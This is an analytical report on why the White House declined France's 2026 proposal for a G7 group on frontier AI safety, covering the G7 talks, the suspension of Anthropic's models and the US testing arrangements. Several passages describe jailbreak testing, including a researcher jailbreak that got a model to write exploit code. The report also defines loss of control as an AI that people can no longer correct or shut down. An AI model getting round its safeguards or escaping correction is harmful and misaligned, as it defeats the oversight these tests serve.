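# Why the White House rejected the French plan for a G7 group on frontier AI safety in 2026

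## What had the G7 agreed on frontier AI before the autumn of 2026?

In the autumn of 2026 France asked its partners in the Group of Seven (G7) to set up a high-level group on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. The United States would not sign a joint statement on the plan. An anonymous White House official, speaking to Politico Europe, called the plan an ill-defined framework that would create unnecessary bureaucracy. After a meeting on 20 October France issued a statement in its own name. Less than five months earlier the United States had approved a G7 text on the risks of AI, and in June President Trump had attended a long lunch at which leaders and AI executives discussed common standards for the technology.

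### How the G7 agrees on a text

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, as the French Foreign Ministry notes in *France's action in the G7* (2026). Its presidency rotates every year, with France taking over on 1 January 2026 and the United States following in 2027. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the country holding the presidency sets the agenda for the yearly leaders' summit, while ministers and envoys known as sherpas work out the policy beforehand.

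The G7 has no charter and therefore no voting rule. Members usually decide by consensus, according to G7G20 Documents, an online archive of the group's papers. In practice, a text is issued in the G7's name only if every member accepts it. A government that objects can hold out until the others soften or drop a passage, and can block the text if they refuse. The others can still publish a text without that government, but not as a G7 statement.

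A G7 presidency can publish a document without every member's approval. Warren and Koch (2025), in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*, distinguish the communiqué, which all the leaders negotiate and accept, from the chair's summary, in which the host may include views that some participants do not share. They count 232 communiqués and 22 chair's summaries. Similarly, below the level of leaders, a joint statement has every member's approval, while a chair's statement represents only the presidency. Neither is a treaty. A joint statement is a political promise, and most of its value comes from having the support of all seven governments.

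Such unanimity has become harder to reach on broad subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a unified closing communiqué. Instead, the leaders issued joint statements on individual subjects where they could agree.

### What governments test for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term applies to different models as newer ones appear. An evaluation tests what a model can do and what risks it carries, either before or after release.

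Hacking is one example. Most software contains mistakes that could let an intruder in, and a model that reads code well may find them before the people who maintain the software do. An evaluator can give the model some code and test whether it finds the flaws, and then whether it can write a working attack. In a separate test of the safeguards, the evaluator tries to trick a model into helping with such requests when it should refuse, which people in the field call a jailbreak.

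Governments already work with AI companies to test their models' safeguards. Before the American developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

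### The Paris declaration of 29 May 2026

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May and agreed on a declaration that had taken months to negotiate. An AFP report in Dawn, *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), lists the United States among the seven countries that reached the deal.

In the *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (G7, 2026), the ministers recognised that AI systems may have faults, such as design flaws or weak cybersecurity, and that "malicious actors" may misuse them for malicious cyber activities or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The list omits nuclear weapons, which usually appear alongside the other three. The Trump administration had therefore endorsed the view that AI could help someone build a biological weapon by the end of May, and did not have to be persuaded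 of it in the autumn.

The ministers said much less about what they would do. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks, and they wanted governments to have "an understanding of advanced AI". They commended the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers voluntarily report how they manage risk. Their only new commitment on risk assessment was to start discussing, during the French presidency, how to make "AI risk assessment frameworks" easier to understand and compare. The talks were to include the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI.

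A risk assessment framework is a method for deciding how dangerous a model is. It sets out which abilities to test, how to test them, and what results should cause alarm. If Britain and Japan use different methods, the same model can look safe in one country and worrying in the other, and neither government can make much use of the other's findings. Comparable frameworks would fix that. But the ministers promised only to talk about them, without naming anyone to lead the talks, setting a date for a result, or agreeing to test any model together. Of everything the United States accepted before the autumn, this promise is probably the closest to what France later wanted.

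The ministers also chose their words cautiously. In the passages on advanced AI, they wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" systems and did not use the word "safety". The British government's page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), however, lists "AI safety" first among the commitments.

Two days before the meeting, French officials said the Americans would not discuss regulating "industry players" in the joint text or commit to tackling the environmental impact of the tech sector, according to Herrero (2026), *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*. American reservations weakened the passage on data centres, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. The ministers' declaration kept a passage on AI misuse, but that passage places no duty on any company. The declaration was also meant to prepare for the leaders'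 meeting at Evian less than three weeks later, according to an AFP report carried by CP24 (2026).

### The order on Anthropic's models

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, and three days before the summit, the US government cut foreigners off from two American models.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic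 could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government cited national security, but Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. It says that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. The company had an obvious commercial interest in arguing this, but it published the names of the models it had used for comparison.

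The shutdown lasted nineteen days. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

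The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement only after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The ones Anthropic listed include earlier access for government testers before a major release, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these concerns testers in allied countries. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

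### The Evian summit

All this was still unresolved, and both models were offline, when the leaders gathered at Evian-les-Bains on 15 June. President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). His government and others now had a practical grievance, because organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of health care, power and water, had been using Mythos before the order to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems.

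The trusted partners scheme came out of that grievance. It would give chosen countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. Three diplomatic sources described it to Reuters, whose report appeared in Arab News as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Delegates raised the idea mainly with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. A White House official said only that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with its security concerns about Anthropic's model. The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that one of the diplomats did not expect a statement on the scheme.

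Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that could be cut off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. An analysis in Al Majalla, *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, treats the scheme as a compromise that would let the United States decide who counts as trusted and on what terms. That seems right, so even the most generous version of the scheme gave the allies a chance of access but no say in how anyone judged the models.

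The leaders' written agreement on frontier models is one paragraph in a long statement on the world economy, the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in the financial sector. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions "in existing G7 groups". The paragraph does not establish a new body, include a plan to evaluate models, or address the biological and chemical risks that the digital ministers had named in May.

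The more ambitious talk took place over lunch on the last day, 17 June. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller AI companies joined the leaders, the first time AI chiefs had attended a G7 leaders' working session, according to the G7 Research Group (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to cooperate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", as Axios reported in *New global order* (2026). He and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led coalition to shape the rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, also called for common standards and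 testing frameworks, and for all democracies to have access to the models, according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026).

The lunch was closed to the press, so it is hard to know how warmly the leaders received these ideas. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum of democracies. According to his account in the Axios article *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, the United States would lead the process, and shared standards would help other countries keep their access to frontier models. OpenAI was promoting the idea, so Lehane may have overstated the support for it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, was less specific, telling the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something." Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be careful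 with it", and added that the United States was leading China. Axios does not quote him on a forum.

Two weeks later Altman set out his proposal again in the Financial Times. This time he said explicitly that the forum should be "US-led" and that it should make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This version of the proposal combined testing standards with access to the models.

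Macron described the result of the summit in stronger terms than any of the written texts did. At his closing appearance (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026), he said that the leaders had agreed to build "a platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies over the coming months, which would set common standards and share findings on security. He did not say that the United States would lead it. He also counted nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. None was devoted to AI, and the growth statement's paragraph on frontier models mentions neither a platform nor common standards. The agreement he announced was therefore oral, by his own account, and he left ministers to finalise the work at a meeting in September.

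## What did France propose, and what did the G7 publish?

Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, took up the work that Macron had left to ministers in June. She told the French Senate on 4 November that she had held two meetings with her G7 counterparts, in September and October, and had sought their commitment to a high-level group on the most advanced models. Politico Europe covered the hearing, and the Greek journalist Κουνέλη (2026), in *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, retold Politico's story the next day.

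### The September talks

Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, said on 4 September that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before deployment and for trusted partner access. She told Axios (2026) that the EU was "continuing to discuss also under G7" how to approach this. Testing and access had come up in separate conversations at Evian, but Virkkunen now described them as a single piece of work.

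In mid-September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed a more ambitious idea, an international body for "technology stability" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed AI safety with G20 countries on 18 September. On 22 September Solomon spoke to his G7 counterparts about setting up a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

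Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board, the body he cited as a model, from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers to the world's financial system and coordinate the rules that national regulators apply to their own banks. It does not inspect individual banks. A board that evaluated AI models before release would be closer to an inspector, so Solomon's version went further than the comparison suggests. His reported description also leaves unclear whether the board would run the tests itself or only choose which models needed them.

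Solomon's conversation of 22 September probably took place at the first of Le Hénanff's two meetings, because the month and the participants match, but BNN Bloomberg does not mention France or a high-level group, and presents the board as a Canadian idea. If it was the same meeting, the ministers had two proposals to consider, and the French one was probably more modest. A group of officials inside the G7 needs no new institution, while a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would presumably need a secretariat and members from outside the G7.

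### The online meeting of 20 October

France's minister hosted the second meeting by video on 20 October. The fullest account is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026). It draws on material that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the day after the meeting, including a provisional Japanese translation of the chair's statement.

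All seven countries, including the United States, took part, along with the EU and the OECD. Japan sent its internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii. Some members may have sent people below the rank of minister, since the statement refers to ministers and "representatives".

The meeting covered AI security and the protection of young people online. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined as guests, but only for the discussion on protecting young people. India was therefore absent from the AI security discussion, the one closest to the common standards and testing frameworks its prime minister had asked for at Evian.

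Fujii told the meeting that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models. He also wanted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started, to respond quickly to new risks. Among other contributions, he offered Japan's cooperation with the other members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing. Le Hénanff later gave the high-level group the same two tasks, but Fujii did not mention the group in the remarks that 春夏冬 reports.

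Japan had a reason to be careful. 春夏冬 points out that creating a new international body would reopen the contest over who designs and leads it, whereas building on existing work lets Japan bring along a framework it already runs. Fujii's remarks, the most detailed record of what any member other than France said that day, fall short of endorsing the French plan, though none of this means that Japan opposed it.

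### What the chair's statement contains

France issued a chair's statement on AI security after the meeting. The title of the Japanese version refers to the "security" of frontier AI models, and the ministers had likewise avoided the word "safety" in their May passages on advanced AI. The Japanese ministry calls its translation provisional, so single words in it are limited evidence.

The text opens with the benefits of AI, such as higher productivity, better public services and progress in science and medicine. It then divides the risks of frontier models into two categories.

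The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Loss of control usually means that a system acts in ways its developers did not intend and people can no longer reliably correct it or shut it down. This can happen without anyone wanting it to, so screening users or banning criminals does not prevent it. The developer or an evaluator has to find the behaviour in the model itself. In May the ministers had described this kind of risk more mildly, as faults such as design flaws and weak cybersecurity.

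The second family is misuse by malicious actors, who might use a model to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The May declaration has the same list, which also omits nuclear weapons. The United States had already approved that list in a joint text, so this part of the statement should have been the easiest for Washington to accept.

The statement then attributes an argument to the French presidency alone, whereas it describes the members as having discussed or considered other points. The presidency recognised that companies develop and deploy frontier models across borders and that the effects cross borders too, so the opportunities and risks are global by nature. The case for a high-level group depends on this premise. If a dangerous model affects every member, each has a reason to want the results of a test by any one government.

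The ministers and representatives discussed "appropriate measures" that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market and while it is in use. Measures before release matter because some harms are hard to reverse. If a model shows many people how to exploit a flaw in widely used software, they will still know how after the model is withdrawn. In 春夏冬's detailed account of the text, no government undertakes to require these measures or to check the results. France also reported that the members' own approaches were converging, which is weaker than the common standards Macron had announced in June.

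The statement is firmer on information sharing. It calls for G7 members to take a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding and identifying the risks and incidents connected with frontier models, and to sharing information about them. The June order on Anthropic's models shows why the allies might want this. With a working channel for incidents, allied governments could have learned what weakness in Fable 5 worried Washington and judged for themselves whether it affected them, though only if Washington had been willing to tell them.

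For the practical work, France considered it useful to draw on existing bodies and frameworks: national institutions, the International Network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, and international and European standards organisations. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. The statement therefore includes testing but leaves it with the International Network, which was already doing that work.

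The high-level group is mentioned as one of several possible ways to strengthen coordination through existing G7 channels. A footnote names four of these channels: the digital and technology working group, a cybersecurity working group of national agencies, the cyber expert group of finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, and the Ise-Shima cyber group in the foreign ministers' track. A track is a line of work with its own ministers and officials. The high-level group would make it easier to coordinate between tracks, including when a serious and fast-moving development connected with frontier models affects more than one of them.

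Suppose a new model proves able to break into the software that banks use for payments. Central banks would need to know which banks were exposed, cybersecurity agencies would need the technical details, and digital ministers would have to deal with the developer. If the attacks came from abroad, foreign ministries would also be involved. Under the present arrangement, each would turn to its own G7 group, and somebody would have to carry information between the groups. A group of senior officials could share that information in one conversation. The word "including" also suggests that France wanted the group to meet in ordinary times, not only in emergencies.

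The statement did not set up this group. According to the text, the members "were able to consider" several options, including this one, and 春夏冬 concludes that nothing had been decided. The account of the statement includes no membership, chair, timetable, budget or power to examine a model for the group.

On the same day, under the second item, France also proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online. The Japanese ministry expects talks on launching it to follow, so enough members were willing to consider a new body when the subject was children. The ministry reported no comparable next step for the high-level group.

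### What Le Hénanff told the Senate

The chair's statement in October gave no indication that the United States had refused to sign a joint statement. 春夏冬's article, published two days after the meeting, does not mention an American objection either. Le Hénanff disclosed the refusal at the Senate hearing on 4 November. She said the initiative had not succeeded because the United States was not prepared to issue a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own evaluation. She proposed resuming the talks in December.

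Κουνέλη's description of the group's purpose differs from the published statement. She reports that the group would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and exchanged information on risks and incidents. The information exchange matches the statement well, but safety assessment does not appear there as a task for the group, whose stated role is to coordinate between the G7's tracks.

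A group that assesses a model's safety needs access to the model, people who can test it, and some agreement on what counts as a dangerous result. Most of the leading developers are American, so access would depend on the companies and probably on the US government too. A coordinating group needs little more than a list of contacts and regular meetings. It could pass on the findings of Britain's AI Security Institute or of CAISI without testing any models itself.

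There are at least three ways to explain the gap. France may have asked for joint assessment in the negotiations and dropped it from the statement when the United States objected. Le Hénanff may have been describing the ambition behind the group, with assessment left to the national bodies that the statement mentions. Or the difference may come partly from the reporting. The sentence about the group's purpose is a paraphrase that passed from her French testimony through Politico's article into Greek, so the word "assess" is weak evidence by itself.

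The first explanation seems the most likely. Le Hénanff told the senators that she had sought a commitment from the other members, and a presidency that does not get one can still publish a chair's statement. It then has good reason to leave out whatever caused the most trouble. Still, the published text supports only the claim that France wanted senior officials from the G7 countries to share what they knew about dangerous models and to have a place to meet when something went wrong, not that it ever proposed a detailed plan for testing models together.

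## What reasons did Washington give, and how do we know?

Two explanations for the American refusal became public in early November, neither from a named American. Le Hénanff told French senators what the United States had asked its partners to do, and an anonymous White House official criticized the plan in comments to Politico Europe. Κουνέλη's retelling of Politico's story includes both accounts.

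### The minister's account

Le Hénanff spoke in French at a public hearing on Wednesday 4 November. *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026), an article for the Senate's television channel, describes the hearing's subject as the government's AI strategy and mentions sovereignty and jobs in its headline, so the G7 talks were probably a small part of the session.

In Κουνέλη's version, translated here from Greek, the minister said that the United States was not prepared to join a statement "at this stage" and had "asked us to wait for the results of their own evaluation". She added that France regretted this but was still moving forward "as Europeans".

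She had led the talks, so she was in a good position to know. She also spoke publicly and under her own name, so the American government could contradict her. But she was describing someone else's request. In the remarks that Κουνέλη quotes, she does not identify the American who made it, say whether it came at a ministerial meeting or through diplomats, or specify the evaluation.

It is hard to tell which way her own interests might have slanted the account. A minister whose initiative has failed would rather report a delay than a rejection, especially if she hopes to reopen the talks in December. But an American refusal also strengthened her case for acting "as Europeans", which suited a hearing on sovereignty. The phrase "at this stage" makes the refusal sound temporary, and it could be her own or taken from the Americans. Κουνέλη also paraphrases her as saying that the United States had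 chosen its own approach, which sounds more final.

The main point is simple enough that translation probably didn't change it, but the meaning of "evaluation" is less certain. The French *évaluation* can mean a technical test of a model or a review of a policy, and the Greek word is just as broad. A recording or transcript of the hearing would give her exact words, though even those might not show which meaning she intended.

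### The official's account

The White House official's comment had appeared by 5 November, the date of Κουνέλη's article. The quotations here are translated from the article's Greek, though the official presumably spoke English. According to the article, the official complained that France had proposed "a body without clearly defined responsibilities" for cooperation on AI, and said the American government feared it would create "unnecessary bureaucracy". The official then pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's initiative joining government and industry on advanced AI.

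English accounts of the dispute usually use the phrase "ill-defined framework", while the Greek version describes a body with unclear responsibilities. Both versions include the same charges of vagueness and bureaucracy, but the nouns differ in meaning. A body has at least members, whereas a framework can be a set of agreed procedures with no members or staff, so someone who complains about a framework may be objecting only to a loose arrangement rather than a new institution. Politico's English text is the authority on which word the official used, so no argument should depend on the Greek noun.

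The official presented the worry about bureaucracy as the government's, not as a personal opinion. In the remarks Κουνέλη reports, the official neither confirmed nor disputed Le Hénanff's claim that Washington had asked the others to wait. The official talked about the group, not the joint statement or any evaluation.

### How much weight the anonymous quotation can bear

A "White House official" could be a senior adviser who took part in the decision or a press aide who had read a short briefing that morning. Without a name, outsiders cannot tell whether this person followed the French talks or compare the remark with the person's other statements, and the administration can easily disown it. Politico's reporters presumably knew who the official was, so there is little reason to doubt that someone in the White House made the remark, but it is much less certain that the remark gives the reason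 for the decision.

This uncertainty matters more than usual because the administration was divided over AI. In May, a technology industry source who works closely with the government described "some differing views in the administration" about highly capable systems, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that in September officials were still debating a proposed domestic regulatory body for AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. The administration therefore had no settled view of AI bureaucracy, and the official who spoke to Politico may have represented only one side of the debate.

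Named officials had, however, made very similar complaints. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser and head of the American delegation, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In May Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", as Axios reported. Neither remark was about the French plan, since Kratsios was talking about global governance and Hassett about approving models at home.

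Another anonymous comment comes closer to explaining the rejection. Ahead of the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December, a White House official said that Washington would press member countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). The same official may have later spoken to Politico, in which case the two comments are not independent evidence.

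These parallels make it more likely that the remark to Politico reflected official policy, but they also make the remark less informative about Washington's view of this particular plan. Complaints about bureaucracy were a standard line by November, so an official could have repeated it to a reporter without having read the French proposal. The charge that the plan was ill-defined is more specific, so it is probably better evidence that somebody in Washington had looked at the plan.

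Kratsios had already set out publicly what the White House wanted from its allies, including regulation "tailored to each nation's priorities", according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The official's anonymity is therefore not a sign that the view was embarrassing. American officials often comment without giving their names, and this may have been just a routine reply to a press enquiry.

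There is little evidence from the American side. Κουνέλη quotes no named American official on the French plan, cites no American document, and gives no American account of the 20 October meeting. On this evidence, Le Hénanff is the only identified witness to what the United States told its partners during the talks.

### How the two reasons fit together

Taken literally, the request to wait means that the United States could sign the same text once it had its test results. The objection to the design, that the group was poorly defined, would stand whether American evaluators found every frontier model harmless or found something alarming.

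Both reasons can be true, since a government can dislike a proposal and also want to finish its own work before signing anything on the subject. American negotiators may have asked for time because the administration had not settled its position, while a White House official who already opposed new bodies gave the press a firmer answer. The request could also have been a polite refusal, since asking for a delay causes less offence than saying no. Or the "evaluation" may have been a policy review that included the French plan, in which case the official's criticism might be an early sign of its result.

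The two reasons also apply to different things. Le Hénanff was explaining why there was no joint statement, whereas the official was criticising the proposed group. If the group had been the only obstacle, France could have dropped it and sought a joint statement on the rest, some of which Washington had already accepted in May.

Le Hénanff's words, at least as they survive in Greek, describe an unwillingness to issue any joint statement, not a dispute over one passage, although France may not have wanted a statement without the group. The request to wait therefore explains more of what happened in October, but it comes from a French minister. The objection to the design comes directly from an American official but does not explain why Washington would have refused a text without the group.

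### What each reason would mean for a later agreement

If timing was the real difficulty, France's proposal to resume talks in December was sensible, provided that the American results were ready by then and the partners knew it. They might not know. Axios reported in September that the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but did not plan to publish it. If Washington keeps its results private too, the other six members will have to take its word for when they are ready. A delay beyond December would also push the question into the American presidency of the G7, when Washington will decide whether to put it on the agenda.

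If the objection was to the proposal's design, France would have to revise it. France could fairly easily make the text less vague by naming the group's members, limiting its tasks and saying when it would meet. The complaint about bureaucracy makes this harder, because a detailed mandate with regular meetings and reporting duties would look more bureaucratic than a loose one. A short mandate for officials who already work in the G7's existing groups might answer both complaints. Redrafting would not help if the official meant that the Super Intelligence Force made any such group unnecessary.

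Some evidence suggests that Washington would accept another form of coordination. At the Evian lunch in June, Trump and senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios. The same month, a State Department official opposed global standards but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). These positions are hard to reconcile, but both leave room for cooperation on terms that Washington chooses. Exchanging information about incidents, which France also wanted, seems closer to the State Department's position than common standards would be.

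In September, Trump himself called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. If that was Trump's settled view, neither a finished evaluation nor a tighter mandate would have been enough to get his signature. But he had joined the discussion of common standards only three months earlier, so his September remark is weak evidence of what he would accept in December.

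## Which American evaluation were the allies asked to wait for?

Le Hénanff told the Senate that the United States wanted its partners to wait for the results of "their own evaluation", but Κουνέλη's account of the hearing does not identify it. At least four American efforts could match that description in the autumn of 2026:

- CAISI's tests of individual models, under agreements with their developers
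- a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and the voluntary review of new models that goes with it
- audits that six technology companies promised to commission
- a report on the risks of AI that Trump requested from his science advisers

The Super Intelligence Force, which the White House official mentioned to Politico, coordinates federal work on AI and might also have been carrying out a review.

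### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The White House had previously prioritized rapid innovation to beat China, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new interest in testing a sharp change.

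CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers may also give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A model with safeguards may refuse to write an attack that it is able to write. Testing it without them shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or a user with a jailbreak.

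CAISI's weakness was turnover among its directors, not that its agreements with companies are voluntary. The administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, who had himself started only weeks earlier, became acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

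By then the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

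CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The testing probably continued. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, but that it might not be able to tell the public what it found. Allied governments could therefore learn its results only if American officials chose to share them.

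In September the White House also moved to delay the allies' own testing. *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House asked some American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to let the US government test new frontier models before the companies shared them with outside evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The request described in the article concerns the order of testing, although the headline presents it as a refusal of independent evaluation. The request became public on 24 September, between Le Hénanff's two meetings with her G7 counterparts.

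### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. He had earlier scrapped an AI order at the last minute while the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to the industry fought over who should be in charge, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. During that fight, announcements about CAISI's testing disappeared from NIST's website.

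Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending American computer systems. Agencies had 30 days, until 2 July, to better protect military, intelligence and civilian networks. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. This is probably the body that PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* calls Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse looks for flaws in software, not in AI models, so it is unlikely to be the evaluation the Americans had in mind.

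The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things that come much closer to the evaluation the allies were asked to wait for. The first is a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency share responsibility for the process. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

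The second is a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the first limited release, and general release may come later. The order describes trusted partners as organisations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. It does not specify whether foreign organisations can qualify, and it does not mention allied governments.

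The order does not mention CAISI by name, and the Commerce Department is only one of the offices that the three lead agencies must consult. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. An ally that wanted to follow American testing in the autumn would have had to deal with at least two sets of officials, one working largely in secret.

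The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. The order sets up no test for the other dangers in the French chair's statement, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not prevent the government from sharing them with allies too, but classified results are easiest to share between governments that already exchange intelligence. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, while France, Germany, Italy and Japan do not. Even under a generous American policy, France, which proposed the high-level group, might therefore have been less well informed than Britain and Canada.

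### The unpublished review framework

The administration presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a few other companies on 4 August, three days after the deadline. Officials said they would not publish it but would hold a public event later that month to promote it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

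Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Fortune (2026), which quotes him, could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism, or something else. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn what it fears most. That argument does not apply to procedural details such as who runs a review, how long it takes and what happens after a bad result.

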